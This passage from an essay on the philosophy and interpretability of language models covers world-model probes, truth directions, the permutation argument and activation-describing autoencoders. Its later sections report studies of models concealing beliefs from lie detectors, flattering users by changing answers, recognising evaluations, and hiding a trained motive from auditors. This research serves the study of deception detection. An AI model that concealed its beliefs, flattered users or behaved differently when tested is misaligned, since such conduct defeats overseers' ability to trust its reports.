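Cao and colleagues conclude that a model can predict legal moves and have a board that probes can decode even though it is probably memorising the statistics of familiar games. The warning is fair, but the evidence for a world model was always weaker in the championship model than in the model trained on random games. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the championship model chose illegal moves about 500 times as often, and their best probe of it got 9.4 per cent of squares wrong, or about six per board. Its training set was also less than a hundredth of the size. The test of different routes therefore mostly confirms a difference between the models that the probes had already shown.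 It does add something important, because editing one position can't show whether the model treats that position the same way whatever moves led to it.

In their own experiments, from November 2026, Cao and colleagues studied illegal moves by the model trained on random games. The model's probability of making an illegal move stays low, though it rises to 7.1 per cent by move 58. Linear probes can distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and can also identify whether a player has used an occupied square, trapped no discs or moved out of turn. To find a sign of illegal moves that didn't depend on labels, the researchers measured how much the activations change from one move to the next, and compared the four moves before a given point with the four starting at that point. On this measure, an illegal move scored higher than a legal one in about 68 per cent of random pairings, compared with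 50 per cent by chance. Using a sparse autoencoder to represent the activations raised this to about 75 per cent.

Such a signal is relevant to Wu's requirement that a mismatch with the world count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just to an observer. So far the evidence is only correlational. Cao and colleagues leave it to later work to test whether changing the signal changes what the model does.

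### When any network fits any algorithm

The editing experiments rely on *causal abstraction*, the idea that a network carries out an algorithm if changing part of the network has the same effect as changing the matching step of the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this criterion is too easy to meet to be informative unless we restrict how we match parts of the network to steps of the algorithm.

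One of their examples is the sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this has two steps:

1. Decide whether the giver is the first or the second person named at the start.
2. Print the name of the other one.

To test whether a model works like this, an experimenter runs it on a second sentence, in which the first person named is the giver. She then copies the part of the activation that is supposed to store the result of step 1 into the model's run on the mango sentence. If the model now prints "Kristi", its output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap. The share of swaps that produce a match is the *interchange-intervention accuracy*.

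The relevant part of an activation needn't be a particular set of its numbers, so the experimenter first translates the activation a into new coordinates with an *alignment map* φ. She swaps some of the coordinates in z = φ(a), which gives z′, and translates back:

a′ = φ⁻¹(z′).

She finds φ by training it to make the swaps come out right. Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be as complicated as we like, a perfect φ exists for any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions. There must be no more possible inputs than whole numbers, which is true of finite texts. The activations at each layer must differ for every input. For every output, each layer must have some activation that produces it. The steps of the algorithm must fit the order of the network's layers, and the network must solve the task. Roughly speaking, the activations then still contain the whole input, so φ itself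 can run the algorithm on it and select an activation that the network only has to convert into the right answer.

In the experiments, this happened even when the network couldn't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible map, they aligned the algorithm with untrained models with random weights, and reached 100 per cent accuracy on sentences like the one about the mango. They also aligned it with the two smallest models, which never learn the task in training.

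The results were different when φ was restricted to linear maps, which can rotate the activations but can't carry out the algorithm themselves. The alignment then came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and it improved over training much as the model's own performance did. We would expect this if the map were finding something that training had put there.

A researcher who allows only linear maps assumes that the model stores the relevant information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that models store some information in other ways, which linear maps may miss. But a researcher who allows any map will find whatever she is looking for, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose a level of complexity in between.

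Two precautions still help. Researchers can fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the map does equally well there, its accuracy is not evidence of what the model has learned. They can also test the map on cases unlike those used to train it. The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

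The Othello results hold up well against this objection. Nanda and colleagues changed the model's internal board by adding a fixed vector for each square, and a fixed vector can't contain a hidden program that plays Othello. The vectors also worked on games that weren't used to find them, and Chawla and colleagues found that similar vectors worked under different rules. Linear probes did badly on an untrained model. The edits by Li and colleagues relied on a nonlinear probe and would have been weaker evidence on their own.

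### What would make it about a board

So the trained Othello model has states that covary with the board position and control its moves, and neither fact is an artifact of the probes. These states meet two of Harding's conditions on representation, information and use. We still need a reason to say that such a state can be wrong.

Chalmers points out that a mouse's map-like representation of places can convey something true or false about the world even though it isn't built like a sentence. A model's representation of a board could have a truth condition in the same way. Each of the 64 squares can be empty, mine or yours, which gives about 10³⁰ possible arrangements, and the model's state would be true if it picked out the actual one.

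In the edits, the experimenters introduced the false boards themselves. As with the state for "plural", researchers would still need to trace the model's own mistakes to errors in its internal state. At an error rate of 0.01 per cent, the model would make about 100 illegal moves in a million positions, and researchers could check whether correcting a single square of its internal board in those positions restored a legal move. The test of different routes also applies here, because if the model's "D3 is mine" state occurs after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board, it seems to be more about openings than about D3.

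It is also unclear which board the state would be about. This question matters for the championship games, which involved real boards, whereas a program generated the random games without one. Suppose a player puts a disc on C3 and the person keeping the record writes D3 by mistake. A model that reads the record will have a state that matches the written game and not the discs on the table. If training gave this state the function of matching the written game, it is correct, like the state that predicted "Sydney" for the mistaken web page. The same state would be a mistake in a model that watched the table through a camera and that developers had rewarded for saying where the discs were.

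## Whether models have internal states that are true or false

A state that tracks an Othello board can be right or wrong only about Othello boards. Language models write about many subjects, so many researchers have looked for a more general state that marks any sentence as true or false. Radical interpreters start from the attitude of holding a sentence true, which is hard to observe in a model, and such a mark could stand in for it. An interpreter could compare the mark with the world. If a model marked "Porto is south of Lisbon" as true, it would be wrong about where Porto is. The interpreter could also compare the mark with the model's output, since a model that outputs a sentence it has marked as false may be lying, playing a part or flattering somebody.

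### The trouble with "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network to classify sentences as true or false from a language model's activations, and it did well on their test sentences. These included claims like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) added negated sentences to a set of common facts in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the classifier's accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. Training it on some other negated sentences didn't solve the problem.

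The classifier may have learned to detect whether the words in a sentence are associated with each other. "Paris" and "France" are as closely associated in the false sentence "Paris is not the capital of France" as in the true sentence "Paris is the capital of France".

A method that Burns and colleagues published in 2022 has a similar weakness. It takes pairs of contradictory sentences and looks for a direction in the activations that separates the members of each pair, giving them probabilities that add up to about 1. It needs no labels, which made it seem promising for radical interpretation. But other properties besides truth divide the pairs in the same way. For example, exactly one member of each pair is true in a possible world where Napoleon won at Waterloo, so the method could just as easily find "true in that world". The method also requires somebody to know which sentences contradict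 each other, and so what "not" means.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, designed their sentences to avoid these problems. They used templates such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and paired many of the sentences with opposites. For models in the Llama-2 family, they computed the average activation of the true sentences, μ⁺, and of the false ones, μ⁻, and took the difference

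θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

as a candidate *truth direction*. The further a sentence's activation lies along θ, the more strongly the probe classifies it as true. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were right about more than 95 per cent of sentences like "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'". Shared wording or subject matter can't easily explain that.

The likelihood of the text can't fully explain it either. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gave France the highest probability of any country, although France makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark also trained other probes to distinguish likely from unlikely endings in text that stated no facts. On sentences where likely endings are often false, these probes did worse than chance at telling true from false.

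They also tested whether changing the state changed the model's verdict. They gave the model two sentences labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a new sentence for it to label, and added θ to the activations at the end of a false sentence. If d is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", the size of the effect is

(d after the edit − d for false sentences) / (d for true sentences − d for false sentences).

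A score of 0 means the edit did nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false sentences as true with the same confidence it has for true ones. With θ computed from sentences about cities and their negations, the edit scored 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model, and the reverse edit scored 0.97. A standard probe trained on the same sentences scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified sentences about as accurately. A probe can therefore classify sentences well without finding the direction that controls the model's verdict.

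Adding or subtracting the direction for likely text also had large effects, of 0.70 and 0.54. Truth and likelihood are strongly correlated (0.95) in the Spanish sentences used in this experiment, so the edits distinguish truth from likelihood less well than the tests of accuracy do.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the trouble with negation by finding two directions where others had looked for one. Roughly, the activation for a sentence is

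a = average + τ·g + τp·h,

where τ is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The direction g separates true from false whatever the wording, while h gives the opposite result for negated sentences. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can't tell g from h, because p is always 1. If it simply adds the two coordinates, it gives affirmative sentences a score of 2 or −2 and every negated sentence a score of 0. A classifier that allowed for both directions distinguished simple true and false statements with 94 per cent accuracy, according to *Truth is Universal*.

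The second direction now looks like a stage in the computation. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on affirmative sentences about cities misclassified almost all the negated ones. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers classified them well. The two directions were about equally strong at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, but the general one was stronger in later layers.

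### Four requirements for belief

An internal state must do more than separate true sentences from false ones to count as a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* means that the marks are mostly right on subjects where we expect the model to know the answers. This is a form of the principle of charity, and it applies to plain matters such as whether it is raining, not to disputes in economics. Models easily meet this requirement on simple sentences. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. On the kind of sentence they were trained on, probes ranked a random true sentence above a random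 false one more than 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Coherence* means that the marks fit together logically and don't depend on wording. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same mark as "The dog is to the left of the cup". The method should also work on combined statements, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that consistent truth directions appear only in more capable models. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on single facts about cities also worked on negations and on pairs of facts joined by "and". They did much worse on "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. Asking the model whether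 a sentence was correct also changed the direction that separated true sentences from false ones. The models tested had at most 9 billion parameters, and the probes read only the last token, so larger models or improved probes may do better.

*Uniformity* means that the same marks, read in the same way, work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein include this partly because, if a model tracked truth differently for every subject, we couldn't find out what it believed about a subject where we didn't already know the answers. In the experiments by Ying and colleagues, a probe trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the others but failed on flattery. The researchers asked the model science questions, then asked again as a user who claimed relevant expertise and stated an answer. The model changed some of its answers to match the user's. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored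 only about 0.55 at distinguishing these answers from ones the model hadn't changed.

*Use* means the marks guide what the model does, as beliefs should. If a researcher shifts the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, a model that uses that mark should become less likely to recommend an umbrella for a walk in the rain. Marks and Tegmark's edits are a narrower test, because they changed only whether the model printed "TRUE" or "FALSE".

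Ying and colleagues came closer to testing use by steering Llama 3.1 8B while it answered 1,024 factual questions and measuring the gap between the log-probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer. Most directions specific to one subject widened the gap, by 0.05 on average, which raises the odds in favour of the correct answer by about 5 per cent. The general direction narrowed it by 0.07. The direction most useful for reading truth across subjects may therefore not be one that the model uses to answer questions, and use remains the requirement with the weakest support of the four.

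### What else the marks could track

A state could do well on all four requirements and still track something other than truth. Researchers need settled facts to train their probes, and for settled facts, what is true is also what most people believe, what scientists accept and what anyone can look up. Marks and Tegmark concede that they can't use their sentences to distinguish truth from what is "commonly believed". *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether the model has recalled relevant knowledge. In chatbots, these states might also track whatever the model would assert in the current conversation.

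There is good evidence against this last suggestion in some settings. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin. For each character, they wrote 120 falsehoods that the character would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light, and 120 on the same topics that the character would have rejected. After training on 300 answers in character, the model almost always identified itself as the character, but the character's false beliefs moved only 0.05 towards truth, on a scale where the average false sentence is 0 and the average true one is 1. When somebody challenged these claims, the model defended them 14 per cent of the time.

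A different kind of training had a larger effect. Teaching a model something narrow and harmful, such as bad medical advice, can make it misbehave on many other subjects. In a Llama model trained this way, the marks for falsehoods that denied or excused historical atrocities moved 0.28 towards truth. When tested on a wider range of false claims, the model defended them 56 per cent of the time and reasoned from them 82 per cent. This is better evidence of misrepresentation than accuracy on true sentences could be, because the marks and the behaviour moved away from the facts together. Ordinary truth probes provided similar evidence when they classified Slocum and colleagues' implanted falsehoods as true.

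Other experiments are less favourable. Ying and colleagues told a model to pretend to be dishonest, and labelled true sentences as lies because they broke the instruction. A probe that tracked literal truth should have scored close to 0 on these reversed labels, but probes trained on ordinary truths scored close to 0.5. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on these labels too, so it wasn't simply detecting truth, since it classified true sentences as lies when the model was supposed to be lying.

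*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who deny known facts, and many failed. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 31 models and on 13 others trained to conceal beliefs that showed up in their written reasoning. Detectors that used activations worked better on more capable models when a prompt asked for lies, but did much worse on the models trained to conceal beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

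### A test that separates the readings

To distinguish between the rival interpretations, an experimenter could write 200 popular myths, 200 sentences denying them, 200 little-known truths and 200 falsehoods about the same obscure subjects. She would then have the model read each sentence twice, once with no instructions and once while playing an uncle who is good at geography but believes every popular myth. The table shows which sentences a probe should classify as true under each interpretation.

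| Sentence | Marks track truth | Marks track popular belief | Marks track what the uncle would say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostriches bury their heads in the sand | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ostriches do not bury their heads in the sand | Yes | No | No |
| The town of Decize is in the department of Nièvre | Yes | No | Yes |
| The town of Decize is in the department of Aisne | No | No | No |

Suppose the probe classifies 180 of the obscure truths as true, but only 30 of the obscure falsehoods and 25 of the myths. Popular belief can't explain this, since most people have no opinion about Decize. If the figures stay the same when the model plays the uncle, they aren't due to what the model would assert in that role either. The obscure pairs also test whether the probe detects only that the model has recalled something about the town, because the model could do that for both the true sentence and the false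 one.

To rule out likely wording as the explanation, she should add negated versions such as "Decize is not in the department of Nièvre", which is false but ends in the expected word. She should take care with the myths, because denying a myth produces a true sentence. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) warns that people can easily do this when trying to write a false sentence with "not".

The experimenter must also check what the model takes to be true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* calls this the model's *default belief*, meaning the view it consistently expresses as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie. The paper checks this by asking each question five times. The main test should use only sentences on which the model's default belief is correct. Myths that the model consistently repeats belong in a separate group. If the marks show what the model holds true, the probe should classify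 these myths as true even though they are false.

Truth and expert opinion still coincide in every row of the table. Sums that nobody has done before, such as 48,317 + 26,958 = 75,275, would help separate the two, because no expert has an opinion about them until somebody works them out. Poulis and colleagues did something similar with smaller numbers. A probe trained only on single calculations scored 0.96 on average on simple sentences about cities, which would be surprising if it had learned only what people commonly believe.

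Some sentences should be marked neither true nor false, such as "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even". *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a probe with only two classes can confidently classify such sentences as true or false. Experimenters should therefore give the probe a third class.

### Who is related to what

Somebody has to supply the sentence that a truth probe tests, so the probe can't reveal what a model takes to be true while the model is reading an email. A list of active concepts can't reveal this either, because the list would be the same for "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." and "Greg is a physicist. Laura is a nurse."

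The *propositional probes* that Feng and colleagues used to read off "Greg lives in Italy" recover the difference. To find which job goes with which name, the researchers compare the activations at the two words along only a small set of directions, the *binding subspace*. If the text pairs the words, their activations are similar along these directions, so "Greg" matches "nurse" and not "physicist".

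The probes were trained on simple templates but also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. They stayed accurate in several situations where the model's answers didn't, such as when gender stereotypes influenced its answer about somebody's job. In such a case the model may print that Laura is the nurse while its internal state pairs her with "physicist", as the text does, so the state and the output have different truth conditions.

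Such states don't have to form one complete picture of a situation. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) decoded the contents of each beaker in a series of chemistry instructions from activations at the words that first described that beaker. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts in which people move objects between boxes, and found that Llama 3.1 70B didn't consistently encode the contents of all the boxes at the last token. A researcher who looked for the whole situation in one activation could therefore miss propositions that the model stores separately.

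The thought log that Chalmers proposes must record attitudes as well as propositions. Propositional probes can extract the propositions, and a reliable truth mark could help to identify the attitudes, although it might not distinguish belief from acceptance. An experimenter could test the two together by giving a model a staff list in which Greg is a physicist and a letter in which he is a nurse, and telling the model that the letter is forged. The probes should detect both "Greg is a physicist" and "Greg is a nurse". If the model uses the marks as beliefs, only the first should be marked as true, and switching the marks should change the department to which the model sends Greg's post.

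## Whether the evidence can single out one interpretation

Suppose researchers found a mark inside a model that showed exactly which sentences it holds true, and in which circumstances. An interpreter could use the mark to work out truth conditions, for example that the model's sentence "Lisbon is in Portugal" is true if and only if Lisbon is in Portugal. Quine, Davidson and Putnam each gave reasons to think that she still couldn't conclude that "Lisbon" refers to Lisbon, because other ways of assigning things to words fit the same sentences equally well.

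### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

Quine imagined a linguist visiting people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "Gavagai!" The linguist guesses that this means "Look, a rabbit!", and her guess works on later occasions too. But "Gavagai" could also stand for attached parts of a rabbit, or for a brief stage in a rabbit's life, since both are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts.

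The linguist could touch the rabbit's ears, then its tail, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The answer should be yes if the word means "rabbit" and no if it means "rabbit part". But she must first know which of the speakers' expressions means "is the same as". If she translates that expression as "belongs with", "yes" also fits "rabbit part". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, her evidence is about whole sentences, so she can change her translation of one word if she compensates by changing her translation of another.

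When a chatbot outputs "A rabbit is not a rabbit part", we can use that sentence to determine whether its word "rabbit" means rabbits or rabbit parts only if we already know what its "is not" and "part" mean.

### Three cities and one predicate

The *permutation argument* makes Quine's point exact. Suppose a language has three names, "Lisbon", "Porto" and "Madrid", and one predicate, "is in Portugal". We could reinterpret "Lisbon" as referring to Madrid, "Madrid" to Porto and "Porto" to Lisbon. If the predicate kept its usual meaning, "Lisbon is in Portugal" would then be false. But if we also reinterpret "is in Portugal" to mean "is a capital", that sentence is true, because Madrid is a capital, and the other two sentences also keep their original truth values.

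| Sentence | Swapped reading | Truth value on both readings |
|---|---|---|
| "Lisbon is in Portugal" | Madrid is a capital | True |
| "Porto is in Portugal" | Lisbon is a capital | True |
| "Madrid is in Portugal" | Porto is a capital | False |

Every sentence keeps its truth value. So does any longer sentence built from these with "and", "or" and "not".

An interpreter can still reject this proposal by considering other circumstances. If Spain moved its capital to Seville, "Lisbon is in Portugal" would become false on the swapped reading, but speakers would still accept it. The proposal can avoid this problem by changing what "is in Portugal" means. We can call Madrid the *counterpart* of Lisbon, Porto the counterpart of Madrid, and Lisbon the counterpart of Porto, and then read "is in Portugal" as "is the counterpart of a city in Portugal". On this reading, "Lisbon is in Portugal" means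 that Madrid is the counterpart of a city in Portugal. Madrid is the counterpart of Lisbon and of no other city, so the sentence is true exactly when Lisbon is in Portugal, wherever Spain has its capital.

Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, gives the general recipe. Let f be any rule that pairs each thing in the world with exactly one thing, so that no two things share a partner and nothing is left out. If a name referred to n, let it now refer to f(n). If a predicate applied to x, let it now apply to f(x). Then

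the predicate now applies to f(n) if and only if it used to apply to n,

and every simple sentence keeps its truth condition. The rule can be as strange as we like. It could pair Aristotle with a small furry animal in another solar system. When somebody holds up a ball and says "that", it could make the word refer to the *Titanic*. Davidson accepted such results. In 1979 he held that nothing favours taking "Londres" to refer to London rather than to Sydney.

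Theories of conceptual role leave open whether inferences among sentences can fix what names refer to, and the argument shows that they cannot. If a reinterpretation preserves the truth conditions of every sentence, it also preserves every entailment between them, so no set of inferences, however rich, can rule it out. Neither a perfect truth mark nor more sentences, even ten trillion, would allow an interpreter to rule it out.

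Some philosophers doubt that the swapped reading fits the evidence equally well, because to recover the ordinary truth condition the interpreter has to use an extra fact about which city is the counterpart of which. *Permutations and foster problems* argues that the principle needed to make the argument for the swapped reading work in Davidson's framework would also revive an old objection to him, that his theory allows "Schnee ist weiss" to be true if and only if grass is green. On this view, Davidson faces either both problems or neither.

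In *Radical Interpretation and the Permutation Principle*, Jackman raises a different objection, that a theory of truth is only part of a larger theory of what people do. Suppose a user asks an agent for a hotel in Lisbon, and it books one there. The booking fits the request on the ordinary reading, but on a reading that swaps Lisbon with Madrid, the user asked for a hotel in Madrid and the agent booked one in Lisbon. A defender of the swapped reading can make the sentences come out right again by also reinterpreting "a hotel in", but the explanation of the booking then relies on a list of counterparts that had no influence on what the agent did.

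### When reference follows truth

A permutation of referents preserves mistakes, since "Madrid is in Portugal" stays false. Putnam's argument, however, might let us reinterpret mistakes as true statements. Suppose a model consistently accepts "Madrid is in Portugal" and "Porto is in Portugal", and rejects "Lisbon is in Portugal". If we may choose whichever referents make the model right, we can let "Madrid" refer to Lisbon and "Lisbon" to Madrid, and the model has made no mistake.

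Lewis's *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) restates the general argument that if the only constraint on reference is that our theory should come out true, even a theory we would call badly wrong can hardly fail to be true. This is because almost any world contains enough things to make almost any theory true on some assignment of things to its words. As PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* explains, Putnam used this argument against metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the world is as it is independently of how we think of it. He didn't conclude that the reference of our words really is this unconstrained.

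Lewis found the conclusion unbelievable, and inferred that something besides the truth of our sentences must constrain reference. He accepted that we can introduce some names by description. A detective may use "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, much as GPT-4 introduced "Marion Starlight" for a figure in the French Revolution. But the words in the description must already refer, so description can't fix the reference of a whole language.

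Causation might supply the missing constraint. The texts from which a model learned "Lisbon" trace back to people who had dealings with Lisbon, so the model that places Madrid in Portugal and Lisbon outside it is wrong about both cities. Putnam objected that a theory about causes is "just more theory". Its sentences use the word "cause", which we can reinterpret as easily as we reinterpreted "Lisbon".

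Lewis replied that this misunderstands the constraint. It requires reference to follow the actual causes, which is different from requiring our sentences about causes to come out true. A rope holds a boat to the quay whatever the word "rope" refers to. A sceptic can always ask what "cause" refers to, and any answer will use more words, whose reference the sceptic can question too. Lewis thought this showed only that the sceptic can't lose the argument, not that the sceptic is right.

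His reply defends the causal constraint against Putnam's objection but doesn't show that the constraint covers every word. Davidson doubted that it could. Williams partly shares this doubt, because a complete account would have to explain reference to numbers and unobservable things, and the meanings of words like "not" and "every". A causal account is most convincing for names like "Lisbon", which a model's training data connect to a single city.

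### Natural candidates

Lewis preferred another constraint, adapted from G. H. Merrill, on which the more natural a thing or class is, the better it is as a candidate for what a word refers to. Most collections of things are not very natural. For example, the coffee in Lewis's cup, the ink in one of his sentences, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe together make up a very unnatural object. Classes also vary in how much their members objectively have in common. Silver things have more in common than metal things, metal things more than green things, and green things more than "grue" things, which in one version are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. For Lewis, the right interpretation balances naturalness against making the speaker's theory true.

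Appealing to naturalness works well against the counterpart reading. "City in Portugal" is not an especially natural class, but "counterpart of a city in Portugal" is less natural because it also depends on an arbitrary list. Naturalness doesn't exclude the earlier reading, though, because being a capital is about as natural as being in Portugal. We rejected that reading by asking what speakers would accept if Spain moved its capital. Naturalness is therefore useful mainly after the interpreter has used such evidence.

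According to Lewis's constraint, "rabbit" refers to rabbits rather than collections of attached rabbit parts because rabbits are more natural. Nobody could discover this by probing a model, since the constraint concerns the things words refer to, not the speaker. If Lewis is right, researchers can ignore the stranger readings for the same reason that geologists don't test whether emeralds are grue. But the constraint gives little help with "zorp", because rain and a wet sensor are both fairly natural candidates.

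Lewis's rule of favouring natural contents could even mislead an interpreter of machines. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that training may give models "alien" contents, such as a state that tracks the truth about common medicines but popular opinion about rare ones. An interpreter who follows the rule will assume that the state tracks the truth about both, and will sometimes count it as wrong about a rare medicine when it has correctly tracked popular opinion. The rule is therefore safer for words that a model shares with us than for states that only the model has.

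### Fahrenheit and Celsius

Davidson thought that the remaining indeterminacy does no harm. The same temperature can be recorded as 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and neither number is more correct than the other. The facts that matter, such as Saturday having been warmer than Sunday, are the same on both scales. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson thought of meaning in the same way, as the structure that all the successful interpretations of a speaker share.

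The permutation argument is a weak reason to doubt that a language model's outputs have meaning. A permutation changes what the words refer to but leaves every sentence's truth condition the same, so a model's outputs can be true or false even if nothing settles which scheme of reference is correct. The argument also applies equally to people, so it gives no reason to deny meaning to models but not to people.

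Davidson's comparison has a limit, because changing scales is harmless only if everyone changes together. If a recipe gives 200 in Fahrenheit, someone who sets a Celsius oven to 200 will ruin the cake. Likewise, if one speaker uses "Lisbon" for Madrid and her listener uses it for Lisbon, her directions to "Lisbon" will send him to Madrid.

### What shared structure can settle

The swapped readings left out the distances between the cities. Lisbon is about 270 kilometres from Porto and 500 from Madrid in a straight line, and Porto is about 420 from Madrid. If the distances between a model's activations for the three names were in the same proportions, only one way of matching names to cities would fit all three distances. A model's internal structure might therefore narrow down what its words refer to when its sentences can't.

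The mathematician Max Newman raised the standard objection to this idea in 1928, and Lewis credits him with anticipating Putnam. If any relation is allowed, then any three things stand in *some* relation with the same pattern as these distances. The match is trivial unless something determines which relation counts.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that the match isn't trivial for language models. His evidence is that computers can build bilingual dictionaries without any translated examples. An *embedding* is a vector that represents a word or a text. In one method, one network moves the embeddings of English words into the space of German ones, while a second tries to distinguish the moved vectors from real German ones. The two networks improve by competing. If the two spaces have a similar enough shape, "dog" lands near "Hund", although nobody gave the program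 that pair.

Søgaard's argument is short:

1. If language models learned only grammar and the relations between words, they couldn't have made such dictionaries possible.
2. They did make them possible.
3. So they learned something more.

He calls this *weak* referential semantics, which relates words to another representation of the world, such as a space of images. *Strong* referential semantics would relate them to the world itself. He claims empirical support only for the weak kind.

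The first premise is doubtful. English\* has the same statistics as English but different referents, so a model trained on it would have the same embeddings. The method would pair the English\* word "dog" with "Hund" and get the translation wrong. The method only requires that people use the words of both languages in similar patterns. English and German speakers probably do so because they live in much the same world, where dogs bark and chase cats. The method's success is therefore good evidence that a model's structure reflects the world, but it doesn't show that the structure determines which word stands for which thing.

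Søgaard answers Newman by pointing out that the measure of similarity between vectors is fixed in advance, so the relation on the model's side can't be chosen freely. This does restrict the possible readings, but something also has to fix the relation on the world's side. Otherwise, instead of the distance between two cities, a defender of the swapped reading can use the distance between the cities they replaced, and the proportions match again. Lewis would say that ordinary distance is the more natural relation. Structure therefore excludes most rival readings if we already accept a constraint like his, but very few if we don't.

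### Translating one model's vectors into another's

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, extended the idea from single words to whole passages. They took pairs of models that turn texts into vectors, called embeddings, and trained a program, vec2vec, to translate one model's vectors into the other's. They used a million passages for each model, with no passage in both sets, so the training data never included two vectors for the same text.

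If F₁ translates from the first space to the second and F₂ translates back, one part of the training penalty is the average of

|F₂(F₁(x)) − x|²,

which is 0 when every vector returns to where it started. This condition would not be enough by itself. A program could send every passage about dogs to the region for passages about taxes, as long as it sent them back again on the return journey. Jha and colleagues therefore added penalties that push the translated vectors to look like genuine ones in the target space, and to keep passages as similar to each other as they were before.

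Each test used the program to translate a vector, then checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates in the target space was the vector for the same text. For the pairs of models in the main test, the nearest candidate was correct between 82 and 100 per cent of the time. With medical records, which were unlike the training passages, the figure fell to 1 per cent for one pair. It stayed at 100 per cent for another pair, but those two models' vectors had matched well on ordinary text without translation.

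These results show that models with different designs and training data can organise texts in very similar ways, but not that this similarity gives the vectors meaning. Jha and colleagues find out what a translated vector is about by comparing it with the target model's vectors for topics or diseases whose names they already understand. The translation carries an interpretation from one space to the other. If nobody had interpreted either space, even a perfect alignment would show only that the two spaces match, and not what any vector is about.

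It matters which space the interpretation comes from. Suppose a space learned from text aligns with one that a model learned from photographs. The photograph space has causal links to dogs and cities through a camera, and an externalist could treat those links as a reason to match "dog" with dogs. The links would then settle what the words refer to, and the alignment would show which words they apply to.

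### A machine that describes activations

Quine's linguist wrote a translation manual from an unknown language into her own. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that does something similar for a model's activations. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers make two extra copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the describer, takes an activation and writes a short English text. The other, the rebuilder, reads only that text and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the pair for making

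1 − cos(rebuilt, original)

as small as possible, so that the two lists of numbers point in nearly the same direction. Nobody has to know what the activation means, which seems to make this an ideal tool for a radical interpreter.

The descriptions have had some successes. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet, the description of its activation mentioned "rabbit", the word that would end the line. On a popular programming benchmark, the descriptions suggested in 26 per cent of cases that the model was treating the task as a test. In ordinary conversations with users, they did so less than 1 per cent of the time.

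Researchers also trained a model to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Auditors who had the descriptions identified the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time without seeing the training data that produced it. Auditors without the descriptions succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

The descriptions differ between tests and ordinary use, which shows that they vary with something real. But a state that tracked only whether a text *looked like* a standard programming problem could produce much the same difference. Describing that state with a sentence such as "I am being tested" would be like the neighbours interpreting "zorp" as "it is raining". We need a further reason to prefer the interpretation that the model represents being tested, for example that changing the state makes it behave as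 if it were no longer under test.

The descriptions are also sometimes false. One referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" in a text that didn't contain it. Anthropic can catch such errors by checking the text, but can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way. Its researchers therefore look for themes across many descriptions rather than relying on single claims, and try to confirm what they find by other methods.

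### Rewriting every word

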